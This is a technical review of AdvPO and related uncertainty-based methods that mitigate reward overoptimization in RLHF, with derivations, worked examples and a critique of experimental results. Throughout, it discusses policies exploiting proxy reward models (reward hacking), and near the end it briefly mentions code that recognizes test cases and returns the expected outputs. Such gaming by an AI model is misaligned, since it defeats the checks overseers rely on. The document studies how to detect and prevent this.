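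AdvPO differs most from a per-response penalty when errors cancel. Suppose, ignoring the references, that the policy produces (0, 2) and (0, −2) equally often. Each response has an uncertainty of 2, so the average per-response penalty is 2. The mean embedding is (0, 0), so AdvPO's penalty is zero. If the second weight is too high by 0.5, the head overrates (0, 2) by 1 and underrates (0, −2) by 1, and the average reward is still correct. Since RLHF maximizes average reward, ignoring this uncertainty is correct under a linear head. The errors stop cancelling once the policy exploits the uncertain weight. If it produces (0, 2) three times as often as (0, −2), the mean becomes (0, 1) and AdvPO's penalty rises to 1, which offsets the whole estimated gain.

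However, the argument requires the same head to be correct for every prompt. Suppose that responses with embedding (0, 2) answer coding questions and those with embedding (0, −2) answer requests for poems, and that the true second weight is 0 for code and 2 for poems. The learned weight of 1 gives scores of 2 and −2, while the true rewards are 0 and −4. The reward model overrates both kinds of response by 2, but AdvPO still subtracts nothing. A per-response penalty of 2 would happen to cancel the error exactly. Here the embedding doesn't represent how the feature interacts with the type of prompt, and AdvPO assumes that such errors are small.

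The lemma also requires both methods to use references in the same way. If the policy always produces (2, 0), a per-response penalty without references is 0.2. With a mean reference of (0, 1), AdvPO has g = (2, −1) and a penalty of about 1.02. AdvPO with references can therefore subtract more than the per-response penalty it replaces.

*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) describes both forms of caution in bandit research. Some rules subtract a margin from the estimated reward of each action in each state, and others start from the set of all linear reward functions that fit the data. Zhang and colleagues argue that too much pessimism stops the policy from finding improvements, so they favor less of it. But plain PPO is the least pessimistic method, and it overoptimizes. A per-response penalty with a smaller b could also subtract less than AdvPO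 does.

A better argument for AdvPO comes from comparing guarantees. Let g′ be the value of g for some other policy π′, and leave out the KL term. If the true head φ\* is in the region, the trained policy's true advantage over the references is at least its worst-case advantage, which is at least that of π′:

g′ᵀφ̂ − b‖g′‖ ≥ g′ᵀφ\* − 2b‖g′‖.

The trained policy can therefore fall short of π′ by at most 2b‖g′‖. The same reasoning for a per-response penalty gives a bound of 2b times the average of the individual norms, which is at least as large. This favours AdvPO when the confidence region is valid and the head is linear, but these are only upper bounds on the loss, so they don't determine which method's policy is better in a given case.

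### What the reference responses do

Writing ē for the policy's mean embedding and z for the references' mean embedding, the adjusted reward splits into three parts:

r_adj(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − e(x,y)ᵀM_D⁻¹ē/λ\* + e(x,y)ᵀM_D⁻¹z/λ\*.

The middle term discourages the policy from moving further in uncertain directions, and the last term pulls it towards the references. M_D⁻¹ makes this pull strongest in directions with little preference data. In the worked example, replacing the mean reference (1, 0) with (0, 1) changes g from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and the adjusted rewards from 2 and 0 to 1.8 and 2. The policy and the references now have the same average amount of the second feature, so uncertainty about its weight no longer affects the comparison.

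According to Lemma D.1 in the NeurIPS version, references prevent AdvPO from being too pessimistic, or pessimistic in the wrong direction, if their average true reward is positive (zᵀφ\* > 0). The argument in the proof is that the extra pull is helpful when the references are good.

This condition can't be checked from preference data, which gives only the differences between scores and so can't establish whether a reward is positive. Even a positive average doesn't guarantee that the pull favours better responses. Suppose φ\* = (1, 1) and z = (1, −0.5), so that the references have an average true reward of 0.5. With M_D = diag(100, 1), the pull on a response with embedding (e₁, e₂) is proportional to 0.01e₁ − 0.5e₂. It favours (0, −2), whose true reward is −2, over (0, 2), whose true reward is 2.

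The references do provide a guarantee that doesn't require a positive average. A policy with the same mean embedding as the references has g = 0, so its worst-case advantage over them is zero. If such a policy is attainable, the best policy's worst-case advantage is at least zero. Leaving out the KL term again, a policy that solves the max-min problem is therefore at least as good as the references on average if the true head is in the region. The better the references are, the stronger this guarantee is.

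Zhan and colleagues give a different reason for subtracting a reference, which is that preference comparisons show how uncertain the difference between two rewards is, but not how uncertain a single reward is. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) require at least that the preference data cover the baseline responses, and they suggest using the preferred responses in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues also used the chosen response for each prompt in their experiments with gold rewards. These responses meet both requirements because they are in the data and are usually better than the alternative.

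### Earlier pessimistic objectives

Most of AdvPO's objective already appears in the 2023 paper by Zhu and colleagues. Their algorithm, pessimistic maximum likelihood, also assumes a linear reward on fixed features and builds an ellipsoid around the fitted weights. It then maximizes

min over θ of θᵀ( E[features of the policy's responses] − v ),

where v is a fixed reference vector. Their solution has the same form as Theorem 4.1: the estimated value minus the radius of the ellipsoid times the norm of the mean feature difference.

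The AdvPO paper illustrates the need for the reference vector v with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Without v, the uncertainty of (1, 1) grows without limit as the regularization shrinks, but with v = (1, 0) it is at most 1. The paper's rule of thumb is to set v to the most common feature vector in the data.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that pessimism can be necessary. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which the policy that maximizes the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons it learns from. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Their general bound depends on how well the data covers the mean features of the best policy, relative to v.

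AdvPO therefore shares several features with Zhu and colleagues' algorithm: the linear head, the ellipsoid, the worst case of the average reward, the subtracted reference and the closed-form penalty. It adds a KL term, takes the reference vector from actual responses, and converts the penalty into a per-response reward that PPO can use. It also replaces Zhu and colleagues' matrix of differences with M_D, which is a step back. Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO on language models with billions of parameters, whereas Zhu and colleagues ran simulations and warned that their algorithm might not be directly usable with neural networks. The AdvPO paper doesn't discuss how similar the two objectives are.

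Other methods avoid the linear head. Zhan and colleagues allow any class of reward functions and keep those that fit the recorded choices almost as well as the best one, but finding the best policy against this set is computationally hard in general. Liu and colleagues use a penalty instead of a confidence region. Their adversary chooses a reward function to lower the policy's advantage over a baseline, and is penalized if that function fits the preference data badly. Under certain conditions, this reduces to training the policy directly on the preference pairs, with an extra loss that trains it to imitate the baseline responses. The imitation loss plays much the same role as AdvPO's pull towards reference responses.

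Later papers still use the worst case over a linear head. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) subtracts a reference policy's expected reward, and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar confidence set to relate its own regularizer to pessimism. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic, then trains the policy without other regularization. AdvPO leaves the reward model unchanged and updates the worst-case head along with the policy.

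### The training procedure

In practice, AdvPO adds a few steps to PPO:

1. Before policy training, compute the embeddings of all responses in the preference data, build M_D and invert it.
2. Sample a batch of prompts, generate responses with the current policy, and compute the embeddings of those responses and of the references.
3. Estimate g as the difference between the two mean embeddings.
4. Compute the worst head and use it to score the policy's responses.
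5. Rescale the adjusted rewards, update the policy with PPO, and return to step 2.

Step 4 needs only one product with M_D⁻¹ per batch. Scoring each response then takes d multiplications, whereas estimating its uncertainty separately would take about d².

Estimating g from a batch makes the penalty somewhat too large, because random variation prevents errors from cancelling completely. With one response per batch, AdvPO's penalty would equal the per-response penalty. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 64. In the example with (0, 2) and (0, −2), random batches of that size would give a penalty of about 0.2 on average, compared with 0 for the exact mean and 2 for the per-response method.

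The rescaling in step 5 compensates for a change to PPO. Zhang and colleagues started from an implementation that divides rewards by their running standard deviation. The standard deviation kept growing during training, which shrank the rewards and slowed learning, so they removed the division. Subtracting a penalty then had a similar effect to lowering the learning rate, so they multiplied the adjusted rewards by a factor to restore the original scale. They describe this factor as the ratio of the running mean after the subtraction to the original running mean. That ratio would shrink the rewards further (if the mean fell from 2 to 1, the factor would be 0.5), so they presumably used the inverse.

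A ratio of means is an unreliable scaling factor in either form. Reward scores have no natural zero, and if the subtraction turns a positive mean negative, the factor becomes negative and PPO trains the policy towards the worse responses. Rescaling also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, because doubling the rewards has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

The remaining choice is b. In the worked example, b = 0.5 gives adjusted rewards of 2 and 1, b = 1 gives 2 and 0, and b = 2 gives 2 and −2. In theory, the probability that the region contains the true head determines b, but Zhang and colleagues found it hard to choose that probability in advance. They tried b² = 1, 5, 10 and 15 (b from 1 to about 3.9). Tuning b this way means the region no longer has a known probability of containing the true head.

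If the average uncertainty of the policy's responses keeps rising late in training, b is too small and the policy is still moving toward unfamiliar responses. If uncertainty is stable but the policy gets little reward on validation prompts, b is too large. The researchers measured validation reward every 100 steps, kept the best checkpoint from each run, and chose the b² that combined stable uncertainty with the highest validation reward. In the human-preference experiments, they also required that uncertainty not be continuously rising at the chosen AdvPO checkpoint. If the validation reward comes from the proxy, as it must when no gold model is available, a high value can result from overoptimization. The choice of b then depends heavily on whether the last-layer uncertainty rises when the policy starts to exploit the reward model.

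## AdvPO compared with other uncertainty-based methods

Zhang and colleagues trained policies with AdvPO in two settings. In one, they used a gold reward model to observe overoptimization as it happened. In the other, the reward model was trained on real human choices, so they had to compare the finished policies' responses.

### Training runs with a gold reward

The gold-reward runs used the same models and data as the test of the uncertainty estimate, again with no KL penalty. Over 1,500 steps, PPO's proxy reward kept climbing on both datasets while its gold reward rose and then fell. AdvPO's gold reward stayed high, and its policy stayed close to the SFT model in KL divergence. The average last-layer uncertainty of the responses rose sharply under PPO but remained stable under AdvPO.

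The stable uncertainty is weak evidence, because AdvPO penalizes a closely related quantity and the researchers chose b² partly to keep uncertainty stable. The gold reward is better evidence, but it only shows that AdvPO beats PPO with no restraint. Stopping PPO early or adding a KL penalty would also have kept the policy close to its starting point. These runs did not include PPO with a KL penalty, so they don't show whether AdvPO improves on one with a well-chosen β.

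### Comparisons with human preference data

In the second setting, Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.05 and compared responses to 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, because its verdict sometimes depended on which response came first. If the two verdicts differed or GPT-4 declared a tie, three people voted.

The table gives the percentage of prompts on which AdvPO won, tied and lost. The p-values come from a sign test, which is not in the paper. The test ignores ties and calculates how often a fair coin would split the remaining prompts at least as unevenly. For example, AdvPO had 62 wins and 40 losses against PPO on Anthropic HH, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

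| AdvPO's opponent | Anthropic HH: win / tie / loss | p | TL;DR: win / tie / loss | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 0.04 | 75 / 7 / 18 | <0.001 |
| PPO with references | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 0.07 | 55 / 6 / 39 | 0.12 |
| Per-response penalty, last-layer uncertainty | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 0.05 | 67 / 3 / 30 | <0.001 |
| Per-response penalty, three 7B reward models | 29.3 / 48.8 / 21.9 | 0.17 | 60 / 7 / 33 | 0.01 |
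| AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 0.34 | 74 / 9 / 17 | <0.001 |

(The 29.3% can't be a whole number of prompts out of 200, so the p-value in that row is approximate.)

AdvPO won more often than it lost in every row. On Anthropic HH, the margins are narrow, and none would be significant after a standard correction for five comparisons. On TL;DR, the margins are unlikely to be due to chance, except the one over PPO with references.

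The sign test accounts only for chance in which prompts the researchers sampled. It doesn't account for the somewhat different policy a second training run would produce, or for variation between rounds of labelling, since they report only one round. Every row presumably uses the same AdvPO policy, so a lucky training run would improve AdvPO's results in all of them.

### How much of the gain comes from references

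AdvPO led plain PPO by 57 percentage points on TL;DR, and by 16 once PPO also had reference responses. The drop is a little surprising, because subtracting a reference's reward changes the score of every response to a prompt by the same amount, so it does not change which policy is best. The subtraction may still help by removing the arbitrary shift in each prompt's scores, which would make the training signal less noisy.

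AdvPO also led its own version without references by 57 points on TL;DR, the same as its lead over plain PPO. AdvPO without references therefore seems to have done no better than plain PPO on that dataset, although no direct comparison of the two has been reported and preferences need not be transitive. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on Anthropic HH to the uneven quality of its reference responses, which is also consistent with good references accounting for much of the improvement.

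References did not help every method. AdvPO led a per-response penalty based on three 3B reward models by 57 points on TL;DR, whether or not the penalty method used references. The smaller reward models may have been too inaccurate for references to matter.

Penalizing each response by its last-layer uncertainty helps separate the value of the uncertainty estimate from that of the adversarial objective. On TL;DR, this method won 50% of comparisons with plain PPO and lost 30% (p = 0.03). On Anthropic HH, it won 33.5% and lost 27% (p = 0.28). The estimate therefore seems useful even without the adversarial objective, at least for summaries.

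The evidence for the adversarial objective is weaker. AdvPO beat the per-response penalty on both datasets, but the per-response version appears to have had no references, so the margin may reflect the references as well as the objective. The paper doesn't directly compare the per-response penalty with AdvPO without references, which would isolate the effect of the objective. On TL;DR, full AdvPO beat the per-response penalty by 37 points and its own reference-free version by 57, which suggests that the per-response penalty was better than reference-free AdvPO. On Anthropic HH, the margins were 11.5 and 6, which suggests that reference-free AdvPO was better. The experiments therefore don't clearly support the argument that AdvPO trains better policies because it is less pessimistic.

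The comparison with three 7B reward models, which also had no references, has the same problem. But AdvPO needed one reward model instead of three, so equal performance would still count in its favour.

AdvPO beat the five-member LoRA ensemble by 65.5% to 19% on Anthropic HH and by 84% to 16% on TL;DR, which are larger leads than it had over plain PPO. The ensemble's poor showing is surprising because Zhai and colleagues had reported that a diversified LoRA ensemble with a penalty stopped overoptimization. Zhang and colleagues tried both an ordinary and a diversified version and kept the better result for each dataset. The penalty may have done worse than no penalty because of poor tuning or weak LoRA reward models more than a flaw in the idea.

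### Checkpoint selection and scale

PPO and AdvPO also followed different rules for choosing the final model. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues took the checkpoint with the highest validation reward. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty not rise continuously. If the validation reward came from the proxy, PPO's rule would tend to pick an overoptimized checkpoint, while AdvPO's uncertainty requirement was a safeguard against this.

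That safeguard doesn't require AdvPO. Anyone can compute last-layer uncertainty during an ordinary PPO run and stop the run when the uncertainty starts to rise. PPO with this stopping rule would have been an informative baseline and easy to run. Without it, we can't tell how much of AdvPO's lead comes from the training objective.

All the policies in these comparisons started from LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023. Zhang and colleagues left tests on models with around 70 billion parameters to future work. They promised in the NeurIPS paper's checklist to release their code on acceptance.

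### Choosing the strength of the correction

AdvPO's b² had to be tuned by trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the strength of the penalty from the KL weight instead. They replace the single reward for a response with a probability distribution p over possible rewards. An adversary may choose a worse distribution Q, but pays for moving away from p:

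r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[ e^(−r/β) ].

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average in the last expression is e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the uncertainty-weighted rule of Coste and colleagues with λ = 1/(2β). The general formula also contains their other rules, since r̃ approaches the plain mean as β grows and the lowest reward possible under p as β shrinks towards zero.

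The normal approximation can be very inaccurate at realistic KL weights. The earlier ensemble scores of 2.0, 1.4 and 0.2 have a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.56. At β = 1, the exact formula and the approximation both give 0.92. At β = 0.05, the weight in the AdvPO experiments, the exact formula gives 0.25, close to the lowest score, while the approximation gives 1.2 − 5.6 = −4.4, far below it. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can penalize uncertainty too heavily in this way, but they still recommend it as the default for small ensembles because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the finer shape of p.

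The derivation also depends on two choices by Hahami and colleagues. One β controls how far the policy may move and another controls how far the adversary may move, and they set the two equal for simplicity. They also assume pessimism to prevent reward hacking. The mathematics does not require this assumption, and their alternative Bayesian derivation gives μ + σ²/(2β), which rewards uncertainty.

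Their adversary works on one response at a time, so the result is a per-response penalty. The same argument can be applied once to the policy's whole average (this step is not in their paper). If the head has a normal distribution with mean φ̂ and covariance M_D⁻¹, the worst-case advantage over the references is

gᵀφ̂ − gᵀM_D⁻¹g/(2β).

AdvPO subtracts b√(gᵀM_D⁻¹g), which uses the square root where the other penalty uses the square. Errors can cancel across responses in both. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, so it is unknown whether 1/(2β) works better than a tuned b.

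*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets the strength from held-out data. Its method, UARM, trains a reward model to predict quantiles of the rating a response would receive. UARM uses the median as the reward and the range between two quantiles as an interval for the true rating. Pan, Yang and colleagues hold back 20% of the training data and adjust the intervals until about 90% of the held-out ratings fall inside.

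UARM then uses the widths of these intervals in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and compares them with one another. Ordinary GRPO gives response i an advantage of (rᵢ − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage raises the response's probability and a negative one lowers it. UARM converts each interval's width into a noise variance nᵢ² and subtracts the average noise variance from σ² to get a signal variance s². The new advantage is

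Aᵢ = [ s² / (s² + nᵢ²) ] · (rᵢ − μ)/s.

In an illustration by Pan and colleagues, a user asks for a brief tip. A concise answer scores 8, a padded one scores 20, and the mean of the four answers is 9. GRPO gives the concise answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. If the padded answer has a noise variance of 81 and the other three have 1 each, then under UARM s² is about 23 and the padded answer's advantage falls to 0.51. The concise answer's advantage also falls, to −0.20. UARM still measures the concise answer against a mean that the padded answer has inflated, so training continues to discourage the better response.

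A pessimistic method lowers the score of every uncertain response, while UARM shrinks the response's advantage towards zero, whether it is positive or negative. An uncertain response with a low score is therefore penalized less than it would be under ordinary GRPO. UARM's formula for converting interval width to noise also seems to contain a mistake. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, but the formula divides the full width by 1.645, which makes the noise variance four times too large.

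To test the intervals, Pan and colleagues kept the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explained. On HelpSteer, UARM reached 0.543, the best competing method 0.527, and an ordinary reward model on a random half 0.357. The corresponding scores were 0.794, 0.770 and 0.563 on UltraFeedback, and 0.985, 0.955 and 0.850 on PKU-SafeRLHF. They did not include AdvPO in the comparison. They write in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they only evaluate reward predictions on fixed data and leave RLHF runs to future work. The calibration also assumes that new responses resemble the held-out ones, which stops being true as a policy overoptimizes.

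### Changing the reward model or the judge

AdvPO varies only the head, so it can't repair an embedding that mixes quality with length or formatting. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the representation itself. Their reward is

r(x,y) = θᵀΦ,

where θ is a list of feature strengths for the response and Φ is a list of weights that all responses share. Every entry in both lists is zero or positive, and each has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. The training objective favours explanations in which most entries are close to zero. The hope is that the model keeps a few features that consistently predict human choices and drops accidental ones. Uncertainty thus enters while the reward model learns, in the features as well as in the head.

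The model was less sensitive to length than a standard Bradley-Terry model. On test pairs where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for the standard model.

The policy results are less convincing. Duan and colleagues used PPO to train two language models with 8 billion parameters and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score rose from 62.83 to 74.98, but the eight scores listed for the model before PPO average 67.5, so the gain is about 7.5 points. Nearly all of it comes from two benchmarks, TriviaQA (up 39 points) and Race (up 17). PPO on 20,000 general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many new facts, so a change in how it formats its answers is a more plausible cause. The other model's listed scores average 62.1 before training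 and 62.3 after, compared with 63.9 for a competing method.

Duan and colleagues also compared the trained Llama model with the original on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model on 50% of prompts and the original on 22%. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the original 31%. These results show that the training helped, but PPO with an ordinary reward model might have helped as much. The paper cites AdvPO but doesn't use it as a baseline.

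*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for pairs of responses that it can rank confidently and sends the uncertain pairs to a stronger language model that reasons before it decides. The stronger judge generalizes better to unfamiliar responses but takes much more computation. On reward-model benchmarks, choosing pairs by uncertainty did significantly better than sending the same number at random, and Xu and colleagues also report improvements in RLHF. Their abstract compares the method with random selection, not with AdvPO.

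Routing uncertain pairs to a judge adds new information, while AdvPO can only make the policy more cautious about the reward model's existing predictions. AdvPO would lower the reward for a good response that looks unfamiliar, but a judge could recognize it as good. But routing depends on identifying which individual pairs are doubtful, and the correlations for last-layer uncertainty don't establish that it can do this.

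### Where AdvPO applies

AdvPO needs a learned reward model whose score is a linear function of an embedding the developer can read, and the preference data to build M_D. A developer who gets scores from another company's model through a text-only interface has neither the embeddings nor the data. A judge model that writes out a verdict has internal embeddings but no reward head that turns them into a score, so using AdvPO with it would require a new derivation.

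AdvPO also does not apply directly when a program assigns the reward, such as by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code, because there is no φ̂ to vary within a confidence region. Policies can exploit these rewards too, for instance by writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected outputs, but the error then lies in what the tests check. If training adds a learned reward to a programmed one, AdvPO could still adjust the learned part.
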